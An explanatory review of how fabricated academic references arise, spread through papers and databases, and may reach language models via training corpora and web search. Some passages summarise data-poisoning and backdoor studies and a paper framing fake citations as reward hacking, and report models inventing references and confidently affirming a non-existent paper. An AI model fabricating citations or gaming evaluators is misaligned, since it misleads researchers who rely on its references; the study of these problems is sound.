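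A forgotten template explains only some of the citations. Harzing read 12 of the most-cited papers that Web of Science listed as citing the phantom. Three included it in their reference lists without mentioning it in the text, as one would expect if it were left over from a template. One did not contain it at all, although Web of Science listed it as a citing paper. The other eight used it to support statements on unrelated subjects. Harzing suspects a combination of numbered references and a fault in typesetting software. For instance, if a leftover sample reference stays at the top of a numbered list, it becomes reference 1, and a "1" in the text that was meant for another work then points to it.

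Harzing (2019) reported in *The phantom reference strikes again* that the count had passed 500 by 2019, despite press coverage around the world. Nineteen journal articles from 2018 and 2019 cited the phantom, and in eight of the 11 that Harzing could read in full, it again supported an unrelated claim. The case is strong evidence that authors, editors and typesetters can all miss a reference to a non-existent work. Most authors who cited the phantom probably got it from a template, so the case is weaker evidence that authors copy references from each other.

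### Estimating copying from misprints

Whether people read what they cite matters for fabricated references, because an author who opens every source will notice if one doesn't exist. Tay mentions an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), based on repeated misprints in citations, that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

Two people who type out a reference separately are unlikely to make the same mistake in, say, a page number. If the same wrong number appears in many papers, most of their authors probably copied it. Let T be the total number of misprinted references to an article and D the number of different misprints among them. Each different misprint needs one author to make it first, and the rest are copies, so the share of authors who did not copy is roughly

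$$R \approx \frac{D}{T}$$

For example, if papers citing an article contain 100 misprinted references but only 20 different misprints, then 20 authors made their own mistake and 80 copied one, which gives R = 20%. Copying a correct reference can't be detected, so the calculation has to assume that copying is equally common among correct references.

The inference that authors who copy a reference have not read the source is weaker. An author can read an article carefully and still copy its reference from another paper to save typing. Authors can also get the same misprint from a shared database without seeing each other's papers. The 20% figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely authors write a reference from the original than of how rarely they read the original. Even so, an author who copies a reference without looking at the source can pass on a fabricated reference as easily as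 a real one.

Errors from a shared source can look like copying. In their audit of computing conferences, Xu and colleagues found 16 papers at three conferences that cited "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real paper, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, is titled "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Google Scholar showed 220 citations for the wrong version. With one misprint in 16 papers, the formula would suggest that 15 of them copied it from another paper. But Xu and colleagues found that the cite button on OpenReview, the website where the AugMix paper was published, produced the wrong title, so all 16 could have taken it from there independently. Since the real paper is easy to identify, this is a reference error and not a fabrication.

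Sources like that button may now matter more than other papers' reference lists. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly get their references from Google Scholar's cite button and 17.9% from publishers' sites, while only 4.8% mostly copy them from other papers. The sample was small, but the differences are large. A mistake in one widely used record can reach many unconnected authors.

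Even so, most of the 739 invalid references that Xu and colleagues confirmed appeared in only one or two papers. The ten most repeated titles account for 48 of the 739. After AugMix, the next two appeared in seven and five papers, and the tenth in only two, so no other title can have appeared more than twice. This fits the finding that language models rarely invent the same reference again. But the audit covered only eight conferences, and the 220 citations of the wrong AugMix title suggest that many more copies of such references exist elsewhere.

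### When a search finds only the copies

Tay describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors had published on similar topics, so many people assumed a chatbot had invented it. But some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay thinks people probably created the reference by confusing two papers or copying carelessly. He adds that the citing papers came from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong. The later citations could have come from people who saw the Google Scholar record or copied another paper's references, or from language models.

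Someone who searches for this title will find a record with 43 citations and several papers that list it. All of this apparent evidence goes back to the reference the person is trying to check. Han, Manoharan and colleagues, in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, call this the difference between being discoverable and being authentic. They found references they could not verify in 69 of more than 3,200 papers, mostly on AI in education, and they were most surprised that such references showed up in the search systems researchers use every day. AI tools that search the web can also mistake a discoverable reference for an authentic one.

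The false record can also spread beyond Google Scholar. Tay points out that many journal platforms link each reference to the reader's own library. For a fabricated reference, the link can open a page that looks like an ordinary catalogue record and offers to order the article from another library, although the order will fail.

A reference checked by Xu and colleagues shows how hard such cases can be to settle. A 2024 paper on computer security cited a 2018 article about detecting malicious hardware with thermal maps. Google Scholar had only citation records for the article, and the same group of researchers kept citing it. The journal had no such article, and the volume and page numbers did not fit its issues for that year. Xu and colleagues suspect that the group was citing an internal or restricted paper. They still counted the reference as untraceable because the article does not exist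 where the reference places it.

Checking a source that does not depend on citations, such as the journal's own table of contents, settles most cases. The librarian Jessica Waite found the false references in the bowel-surgery paper this way, and the same check would have exposed the Van der Geer article immediately, however many papers cited it.

Large audits cannot do this for every reference, and the audit by Zhao and colleagues has the same circularity. If Google Scholar lists a work only because other papers cite it, the audit accepts the work when there are at least three such papers. They chose three so that a fabricated reference would not pass merely because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that cites it. But the Van der Geer article, with more than 500 citing papers, would pass.

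No citation threshold can fully separate real works from copied fabrications. Raising it would misclassify more real works, since a genuine but obscure conference paper may have only one or two citations, and lowering it would let more fabrications through. Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise when they repeated their analysis with a threshold of two. They did not report results for a higher threshold, which might have shown how many frequently copied fabrications the rule accepts. If copying increases, their method will miss a growing share of fabricated references.

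Zhao and colleagues also measured how many references lead only to such traces. They counted a reference as a citation-only entry if they could not match it to any publication but found either a citation record for it on Google Scholar or its exact title in another paper there. The share of these entries has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives they studied. They conclude that fabricated references are becoming embedded in the tools people use to verify references.

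The measurement supports part of that conclusion. Zhao and colleagues included entries regardless of how many times each was mentioned, so the rise shows that more references without a traceable source are visible in Google Scholar, but not that later authors are copying them. Some of these references may also be real works that Google Scholar has not yet found online. To measure copying, researchers would have to take a set of confirmed fabrications, for example from 2024, and count how many later papers repeat each one.

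### Invented authors and fake papers

Unlike the cited documents in all these cases, some documents credited to invented authors do exist. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on a preprint by researchers from Samsung and the University of Warsaw about names that language models produce repeatedly. When asked to make up an expert, a model will often use the name Elena Vasquez or Marcus Chen, and certain names tend to appear together. These two appear as volcano experts, astronauts and podcast hosts in hundreds of AI-generated texts.

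Invented names have also been listed as co-authors. The researchers searched for such names on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where anyone with a free account can upload a file and get a DOI. They found 1,655 records that listed these names, cited journals that do not exist as the place of publication, and gave false publication dates, often earlier than the upload date. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index such papers without verifying the authors. On ResearchGate, a social network for researchers, the same names make up whole research groups.

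These papers weaken the protection that databases such as OpenAlex get from dropping unmatched references. A reference to one of the Zenodo files has a working DOI, a matching title and a document at the other end, so it passes any test of whether the work exists. Strictly speaking, the reference is not fabricated, but the authors and journal it lists are. The names alone prove little, because real people are called Marcus Chen, but the false journals and dates are much better evidence. The researchers also warn that it may soon be impossible to tell from the names which model wrote a text, since newer models are trained on a web already full of them.

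Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake papers that cited real work. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking Google Scholar for recent citations of her work when she found that one of the citing papers, on SSRN, was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. Its six authors did not exist, but three had the same affiliations as O'Brien, Liebel and Baltes.

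The copy's reference list contained many works unrelated to its subject, and one researcher's papers appeared especially often. Liebel looked at a 2025 conference paper by that researcher, which Google Scholar credited with 91 citations. Only four came from publications of the two main computing societies, and the rest from preprint servers. On SSRN, Liebel found 15 fake articles that cited the conference paper and quickly traced them to the real papers they had copied. Liebel also opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited it, and none mentioned it.

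The researcher denied any involvement, reported the articles to the preprint servers and suggested that an impersonator was responsible. A second researcher, whose work the fake paper cited frequently, also denied involvement and asked SSRN to remove the paper. SSRN has since removed all 15 articles, but nobody has established who uploaded them. The obvious motive is to raise someone's citation count, but Liebel and Baltes point out that a rival could also create fake citations to make a colleague look dishonest. An unusual citation count is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of who is to blame.

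### Who gets the credit

A fabricated reference raises a researcher's citation count when software links it to one of their real papers, either because the details are similar, as in Cabanac's case, or because the reference carries that paper's DOI. Fake papers that cite real ones also raise citation counts. Naming a researcher in a fabricated reference does not automatically do so. OpenAlex drops the reference if it finds no match. The standard reports in Web of Science include only works with a full record, so the hundreds of citations of the Van der Geer article added nothing to anyone's total there.

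Fabricated references name a different mix of people from genuine ones. In the comparison of cited authors mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that those in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match a real researcher's profile, which suggests that many of the names are invented. Those who did match had more publications and 58.3% more citations than the comparison group. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have a male name, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies that roughly 84% of the authors in the comparison group had male names and about 90% of those in fabricated references.

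Part of the difference in prominence may come from how Zhao and colleagues matched names to researchers. They had only names, so they collected all the papers under each name and kept those close in subject to the citing paper. An invented author with a common name could still match several real people in the same field, whose combined output would look like that of one very productive researcher. Results were similar when they made the subject filter stricter or looser, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They call the evidence on gender suggestive, and it also depends on software that guesses gender from first names.

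Zhao and colleagues estimate that fabricated references made up less than 2% of all references in each of the four archives, so the average researcher's citation count would hardly change even if databases credited every one of them to a real person. But Harzing remarks that for an individual, 400 undeserved citations could make the difference between a mediocre and a good record, or decide whether they get a job.

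Language models could shift far more credit by recommending real papers than by inventing them. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with similar papers that had none. The genuine references in the affected papers also favoured more productive and more highly cited authors. This would be expected if a model had suggested many of them, since GPT-4 mostly proposed famous papers in the experiment by Algaba and colleagues. But affected papers also tend to have less experienced authors, and newcomers to a field may cite its best-known researchers even without a model's help.

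## What training corpora take in and what models learn from it

A fabricated reference can affect later models through training only if it gets into a training corpus and a model then learns it. When developers describe a corpus in detail, readers can fairly easily find out whether it includes papers and what happens to their reference lists. Whether a model learns a particular reference depends largely on how many copies of it the corpus contains.

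### Scholarly papers in training corpora

The Allen Institute for AI assembled Dolma 3 Mix, one of the best-documented recent corpora, for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the corpus contains 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 805 billion (13.6%) come from academic PDFs. The institute's crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and had collected 238 million PDFs by December 2024, which filtering reduced to 108 million. Another 50.8 billion tokens come from the LaTeX files of arXiv papers up to April 2023. About three-quarters of the corpus is ordinary web pages, and some of those will contain reference lists too.

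*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text only. Its papers come from PubMed Central, arXiv and peS2o, a collection of open-access papers that software has converted to plain text. peS2o is derived from S2ORC, a larger corpus of scientific papers. The Common Pile takes 6.3 million papers from peS2o, the newest from October 2024.

In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the Darwin-Science corpus from about 900 billion tokens of academic books and papers. Part of the corpus comes from the copies of PubMed Central, arXiv and S2ORC in TxT360, an open dataset from 2024.

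PubMed Central and arXiv are standard sources for training corpora, and two of the four archives in which Zhao and colleagues measured fabricated references. The scholarly text in these corpora mostly dates from 2024 or earlier, but fabricated references rose most steeply from mid-2024, so models trained on these corpora were trained on only the beginning of the rise. Only newer corpora can include the estimated 147,000 fabricated references from 2025.

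Commercial developers may well have trained their latest models on papers from 2025, but outsiders can rarely check. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) write in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* that OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details of their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. A summary that names datasets and websites could reveal that a developer used arXiv, but not whether the developer kept the papers' reference lists.

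### What cleaning removes

Developers clean a corpus before training on it. The main steps these three projects describe remove spam, text in other languages, scanning errors, personal data and duplicates. None of these steps involves looking up references or checking whether a journal has retracted a paper. A fabricated reference is well-formed English text, so filters for garbled or low-quality writing are unlikely to catch it.

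Dropping retracted papers would help only a little, because retraction is slow. The education journal's editorial with at least nine false references appeared in May 2026, and the publisher retracted it in November. A developer who collected text that summer would have included it even with a retraction filter.

Removing reference lists altogether would be more effective, and Qin and colleagues do this. They split each document into pieces of 1,024 characters and use a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, to delete material of little value, including tables of contents, web addresses and references. This step shrank the corpus by 20%. They regard reference lists as noise that distracts a model from the science, and were not trying to remove false references. They also found that raw scientific text barely improved their models' test scores.

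Deleting reference lists from training data also gives models less opportunity to learn real references. If every developer did it, models might invent more references when they write without search. The citations in the body text would presumably remain, so a sentence that credits a finding to a non-existent paper would still include the invented author's name and the year.

The other two projects seem to keep reference lists. *Olmo 3* lists the steps for processing academic PDFs, and these include removing web addresses but not reference lists. *The Common Pile v0.1* explains how software converted papers from PubMed Central and arXiv into text, and does not mention removing references at that stage.

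*Data Darwinism Part I* describes the closest thing to a check that references exist. Qin and colleagues rank ways of processing data in ten levels, and at one of the higher levels software would find the works a document cites and add background from them. Such software would presumably notice when it could not find a cited work. Darwin-Science stops one level below this.

| Corpus | Scholarly text | Reference lists | Duplicates removed |
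|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 Mix (*Olmo 3*) | 805 billion tokens of academic PDFs, 51 billion of arXiv papers | No removal among the steps for PDFs | PDFs that are at least 75% similar; in web text, also repeated strings of 500 bytes or more |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | PubMed Central, arXiv and 6.3 million papers from peS2o | No removal among the conversion steps | Documents that share over 90% of their 20-token sequences |
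| Darwin-Science (Qin and colleagues) | About 900 billion tokens of books and papers | A language model deletes them | Near-identical documents |

### How many copies survive

Removing duplicates could reduce a widely copied fabrication to a single occurrence. Most deduplication methods compare whole documents, however, so two otherwise different papers that share a false reference both stay in the corpus.

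Some methods also detect repeated passages. For web text, the Olmo 3 developers removed repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one copy of each. A 40-token reference is about 160 bytes, so this rule would normally miss it. The rule would catch a longer stretch of a reference list that one author had copied word for word from another.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the same institute, reports a stricter method that removed every paragraph that exactly repeated an earlier one. These made up 18.7% of the paragraphs remaining at that stage. If each reference was its own paragraph, this would have left one copy of each identically formatted reference. But journals format references differently, and changing "and" to "&" is enough to make two copies count as different.

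Developers also repeat text on purpose. The arXiv papers in Dolma 3 Mix amount to 21.4 billion tokens, but repetition brings them to 50.8 billion in the training mix, so the average paper appears about 2.4 times. The Common Pile's developers repeated the best sources up to six times in a training run of one trillion tokens. A corpus can also contain the same paper as both a preprint and a journal article. A reference that occurs in only one paper may therefore come up several times in training, though hardly hundreds of times.

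### Why the share of tokens says little

At about 40 tokens each, the 147,000 fabricated references estimated for 2025 come to roughly 6 million tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is

$$\frac{147{,}000 \times 40}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.00004\%$$

Training corpora vary in size, but fabricated references would make up a tiny share of them regardless. The 147,000 fabricated references would be 0.0001% of a corpus as large as Dolma 3 Mix. That count covers only four archives, so the total for all scholarly literature is higher, but even ten times as many references would be only 0.001% of such a corpus.

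Real references also take up tiny shares of the training data, and models still learn some of them. As described below, GPT-4.1 gave an almost perfect reference to a paper with 1,248 citations. If each citing paper contributed one copy of the reference, those copies would total about 50,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of the 6 million tokens in the fabricated references. But the copies all repeat one entry, while the fabricated references are spread over a huge number of different entries.

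When a model writes a reference, what it learned from other references matters far more than what it learned from recipes or computer code, so the fabricated share of references is a better measure than the fabricated share of the whole corpus. Zhao and colleagues put the fabricated share of references in arXiv papers at 0.39% in August 2025, about ten thousand times the share of tokens calculated above. The share could be higher still on a narrow topic with few real papers. But more than 99% of the references in the arXiv papers were not fabricated, so the false ones can't have much influence on what a model learns about references in general.

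### Repetition and recall

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) uses citation counts to study how repetition affects recall, because the more papers cite a work, the more copies of its reference a corpus is likely to contain. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and looked up the 100 results in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 did not exist.

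For 81 of the real papers, Niimi used software to score how similar GPT-4.1's entry was to the true one. The similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. A tenfold increase in citations added about 0.2 to the score, where 1 is a perfect match. Niimi then fitted a curve:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln c)}}, \qquad \beta_0 = -2.360, \quad \beta_1 = 0.523$$

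Here c is the number of citations and s is the similarity, rescaled so that the worst entry in the sample gets 0 and the best gets 1. The curve reaches 0.5 at about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing references to recalling them, and says recall is nearly word for word at 1,248 citations and above.

The general trend is convincing, but the two thresholds are not. The first is the midpoint of a fitted curve, and a curve of this shape would have a midpoint even if accuracy rose smoothly. The second is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly. GPT-4.1 still made errors on papers with more citations, including the wrong year, journal, pages and last author for a paper on retrieval with 12,218 citations. Only 15 of the 100 references were fully correct, although about half of the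 100 had more than 818 citations.

Niimi also compared the more-cited half of the references with the less-cited half, scoring each reference 2 if correct, 1 if partly correct and 0 if fabricated. The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. This comparison is partly circular, because a fabricated paper normally has no citations and so falls into the less-cited half. If all 17 fabricated references were in that half, the real papers there averaged 1.09, so excluding the fabricated ones removes most of the gap.

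Citation counts only roughly measure how many copies of a reference are in the training data. Niimi collected the counts in October 2025, but GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024, so the counts include many citations the model could not have learned from. This makes the number of copies needed for recall look too high. The counts also miss copies on web pages and in repeated versions of the same paper, which has the opposite effect.

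Some parts of a reference also need more repetition than others for a model to learn them. In Niimi's sample, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. The year's accuracy was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 guesses the year from when a topic was popular. These results broadly agree with earlier studies reviewed by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which titles were consistently the most accurate part and DOIs the least. So a model that had learned a fabricated reference might repeat only its title and first author and make up the rest, which a search for exact copies would miss.

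How much a model recalls also depends on the prompt. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), an earlier report with the same main figures, contrasts these results with research in which models reproduced memorised text only when the prompt supplied enough context. GPT-4.1 recalled famous papers from little more than a topic name. A model might recall a rarer reference only if an author's draft closely resembled the passage that originally cited it.

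### Planting false text on purpose

Citation counts can show only a correlation. Researchers who plant text in a corpus themselves can test what it does to the model.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) planted false medical information in The Pile, a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could make models give harmful medical information. According to the paper's supplement, most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed Central and from abstracts. A model's medical knowledge can therefore depend heavily on the same literature in which auditors have found fabricated references. As a safeguard, Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, which avoids having to find every false statement in the corpus.

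Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a larger corpus dilutes planted text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, giving larger models more text. The planted documents taught the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. The number of planted documents needed stayed nearly constant, even though the largest corpus was about 43 times the size of the smallest.

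This is strong evidence against dismissing fabricated references just because they make up 0.00004% of a corpus. But it does not show that models will learn them, because scattered fabrications differ from an attack in two ways.

An attacker plants many documents that all repeat the same association, so the model is trained on it many times. The fabricated references in papers mostly have different titles and authors, so a hundred of them are more like a hundred attacks with one document each.

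A fabricated reference on single-session therapy also appears in the same sort of passage as many real references on the topic, and the model learns from all of them. A backdoor's trigger, by contrast, is typically a phrase that rarely occurs in ordinary text, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model to respond to it differently.

A paper mill or someone trying to inflate a citation count could come closer to a deliberate attack. The 15 fake SSRN articles all cited the same real conference paper, but the same method would work for a paper that doesn't exist. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that larger corpora would offer little protection against it.

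### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing, has spread from old papers into language models without anyone planting it, as far as is known. A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym flagged it on PubPeer in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Alexander Magazinov, who co-wrote the tortured-phrases preprint, then found it in several other papers, mostly by authors from Iran. He suggested that it came from a two-column 1959 article in which "vegetative" stood directly opposite "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

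Snoswell and colleagues traced the phrase to two badly scanned papers from the 1950s. It reappeared in papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it.

To test whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", the researchers gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had also learned it. In one test of GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

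There is good evidence that the models learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of where they learned it. GPT-3 was trained on different data from GPT-2, but it was also far larger, and larger models tend to memorise more. Confirming the source would require searching the training data, which OpenAI has not published.

The case also suggests that a model can recall a phrase without hundreds of published copies. The phrase became more frequent in papers only in the 2020s, and GPT-3 came out in 2020, so few papers can have contained it when OpenAI collected the training data, though each may have been on several websites. The test was easy because the prompts came from the papers where the error began, so it does not show how often a model would use the phrase when someone asks for help with a new paper on microscopy.

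Removing such an error is difficult. A filter could delete every page that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense, including their own. The same applies to fabricated references, because news reports and PubPeer comments repeat a false title to expose it. A corpus that includes them gains more copies of the title along with the warning.

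### Which fabricated references could a model learn?

Most fabricated references probably occur too rarely for models to learn them. In Xu and colleagues' audit of computing conferences, nearly all invalid references appeared in only one or two papers. Niimi's curve gives a similarity of 0.12 for a work with two citations, close to the worst entry in the sample. Even that figure may be too high, because Niimi scored only papers that GPT-4.1 named, and a model may never name a work it has seen once or twice. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that models get many facts wrong if the corpus states them only once.

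The few references that many authors have copied are better candidates. The curve gives 0.40 for the non-existent paper with 43 citations that Tay described, and 0.71 for the invented Van der Geer article, which more than 500 papers cite. Elsevier also printed the Van der Geer reference in its instructions to authors, so there are many more copies on the web, and a large model could probably complete it from the first few words. But neither reference seems to have come from a language model.

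There is little evidence on whether models learn references that earlier language models made up. Zhao and colleagues write that "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations", while Xu and colleagues say only that future models may reproduce them, but neither team tested this. The nearest thing to a test is an experiment by Topaz and colleagues, in which models hardly ever reproduced a fabricated reference, even when prompted with the passage that cited it. This suggests that fabrications seldom return through training, although some of the models may never have seen the citing papers, because they were too recent or the developers did not include them.

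An open corpus such as Dolma 3 Mix would allow a direct test. Researchers could search it for references known to be fabricated, count the copies of each, and see how often a model trained on the corpus completes them correctly when given the first author and the opening words of the title. They would need to compare the results with those for equally plausible references that are not in the corpus. GPT-4o produced the Schleider, Abel and Weisz reference from familiar names and stock phrases, and another model might generate much the same entry without having been trained on it.

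## Whether contamination grows from one generation of models to the next

Contamination grows from one generation of models to the next only if false references in papers make the next models' suggestions less reliable, and those suggestions then lead to more false references in papers. Later models may learn or look up some fabricated references without this happening. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways it could happen: authors and automated tools build on earlier reference lists, which spreads false entries from paper to paper, and developers train models on the same open-access papers that the audit examined. Xu and colleagues warn that errors could amplify over generations of models until researchers have to distrust citations by default. Neither team tested whether this happens.

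### Model collapse

Zhao and colleagues cite *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) in support of the training loop. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when each model is trained on the previous model's output.

The main mechanism is sampling. Suppose a model has learned the real literature perfectly and writes N references, which become the only training data for the next model. If a paper has probability p of appearing in each reference, the chance that it never appears is

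$$(1-p)^N$$

With N at 100,000 and p at 1 in 100,000, this chance is about 37%. A paper ten times as common has only about a 0.005% chance of being missing. The next model can't learn a paper that is missing from its data, so the paper won't appear in its output. Over many rounds, rare works disappear and famous ones take their place. Models also make errors because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit. The next model then learns these errors as if they were facts.

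Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text worse than the first one did. They produced common phrases more often, but also produced text that the original model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church-building, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, later models got only slightly worse.

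Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. The team trained series of small language models on children's stories, and other kinds of models on images and molecules. The models got worse when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed about as good as before when it was added to the earlier data, including the original real data.

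For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they also proved a limit. Let e<sub>1</sub> be the first model's error and e<sub>n</sub> the error after n rounds:

$$\text{replacing: } e_n = n\,e_1 \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } e_n \leq \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e_1 \approx 1.64\,e_1$$

Replacing the data in each round multiplies the error by ten after ten rounds, while accumulating it raises the error by at most 64%, no matter how many rounds there are. Accumulation limits the error because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total, so its errors matter less. The proof assumes that batches are the same size. If the amount of AI-written text grew quickly from year to year, new batches would not become a smaller share of the total.

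Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions, some of which conflict. One researcher may mean that the error grows without limit, another that it grows at all, and a third that rare data disappear. The same experiment can therefore show collapse under one definition but not another. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all real data after each round.

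### What collapse research implies for references

Scholarly corpora keep old papers as new ones are added, so a training corpus assembled in 2027 can still include papers from 1995, whose reference lists contain no AI fabrications. Authors and reviewers also remove some of the false references that models suggest, whereas in the collapse experiments the models' output was passed on unchecked. The older papers and the checking both make a runaway decline in the quality of references unlikely.

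But a model can avoid collapse and still fabricate references. These studies measure average quality over all of a model's output, and fabricated references are such a small share of a corpus that a change in how a model handles them would hardly affect the average. The limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved also applies to average error, so a model could still learn a particular false title that many papers repeat.

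The sampling mechanism applies more directly to the loss of obscure real papers than to the spread of invented ones. GPT-4 mostly suggested famous works in the experiment by Algaba and colleagues. If many authors follow such suggestions, new papers will cite little-known works less often and add fewer copies of those references to the next corpus. Models already fabricate more where the literature is thin, so this could increase fabrication even if no model learned a false reference. But the older papers that cite obscure works would remain in the corpus, which should slow the process.

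### A simple model of the feedback

The following model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let f be the share of references in new papers that are false. Authors take a share u of their references from AI, and a share s of the false ones survives every check by authors, reviewers and editors. A model invents references at a rate h, and the false references already in papers add k times f to that rate. From one round to the next,

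$$f_{n+1} = us\,(h + k f_n)$$

If u, s, h and k stay the same, the rate settles at

$$f = \frac{ush}{1 - usk}$$

Suppose authors take 20% of their references from AI (u = 0.2), 80% of the false ones survive (s = 0.8), and the model invents 2% of its references (h = 0.02). Without feedback, 0.32% of references in papers are false. If k is 1, the model also passes on false references as often as they occur in new papers. The rate then rises to 0.37% in the second round and 0.38% in the third, after which it hardly changes. Each round adds only 16% as much as the one before, because authors take a fifth of their references from AI and catch some of the false ones.

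| Change from the starting values | False references without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| Half as many references from AI, or half as many false ones surviving | 0.16% | 0.17% |
| Model invents half as often | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| Feedback ten times weaker (k = 0.1) | 0.32% | 0.33% |
| Feedback twice as strong (k = 2) | 0.32% | 0.47% |
| Model invents twice as often | 0.64% | 0.76% |
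| Twice as many references from AI | 0.64% | 0.94% |
| 90% of references from AI | 1.44% | 5.14% |

The rate falls most when researchers check references or rely less on AI, because both reduce new fabrications and weaken the feedback. Using a model that invents fewer references helps almost as much. Removing the feedback would lower the rate only from 0.38% to 0.32%. Feedback becomes important when AI supplies most references (last row).

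Contamination keeps growing from one generation to the next if usk reaches 1. With k at 1, this would require authors to take every reference from AI and check none of them. With the starting values of u and s, k would have to be 6.25, so models would have to repeat false references far more often than papers contain them. Even then, f could not exceed the product us, which is the rate if everything the model suggested were false.

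For training, k is probably well below 1. A corpus contains decades of older papers, which dilute the newest ones, and most fabricated references probably occur too rarely for a model to learn them. The formula leaves out people copying references from each other, which would add to the feedback whether or not they used AI.

The share of false references in papers is almost no guide to how strong the feedback is, because different assumptions can produce the same share. The starting values give almost the same rate as Zhao and colleagues' estimate for arXiv in August 2025 (0.39%). But the rate is also 0.39% if authors take 5% of their references from AI, 22% of the false ones survive, and the model invents 35% of the references it gives, about the average that Topaz and colleagues measured for 2026 models without search. Feedback then accounts for only about a hundredth of the rate, so the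 match with the arXiv estimate is not evidence for the starting values.

Falling fabrication rates don't rule out growing contamination either. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. With k at 1, feedback could add no more to the rate than the share of false references in papers, which was below 2% in all four archives that Zhao and colleagues studied. A drop of 37 percentage points would hide an increase that small.

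The same paper argues that fabrication persists partly because developers tune models in a way that rewards answers that look well supported. To an evaluator who doesn't check, a fabricated reference looks as good as a real one. If this is right, h would stay above zero even for a model trained on a corpus with no fabricated citations.

### Searching a contaminated web

False references can return to models much faster through retrieval than through training, because a model with web search can read one as soon as a search engine has indexed the page.

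Tay tried this with the non-existent paper that has 43 citations in Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-5.2 Instant, confidently replied that the paper existed. It gave as its source a page from another journal that merely cited the paper. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes found a social media post that exposed the reference as false, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. This was an informal trial of one reference, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often.

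The mistake is easy to make because the only pages that match an invented title are usually those that cite it. To avoid it, a model would have to treat a missing page as evidence that the article doesn't exist, for example when the journal's table of contents doesn't list it. Tay is unsure whether models can learn to do this the way librarians do.

Google Scholar's citation-only records add to the risk indirectly. Tay notes that Google Scholar blocks automated visitors very strictly, so models usually can't read these records. But the details reach the open web through other sources, such as library catalogues, reference managers and academic social networks.

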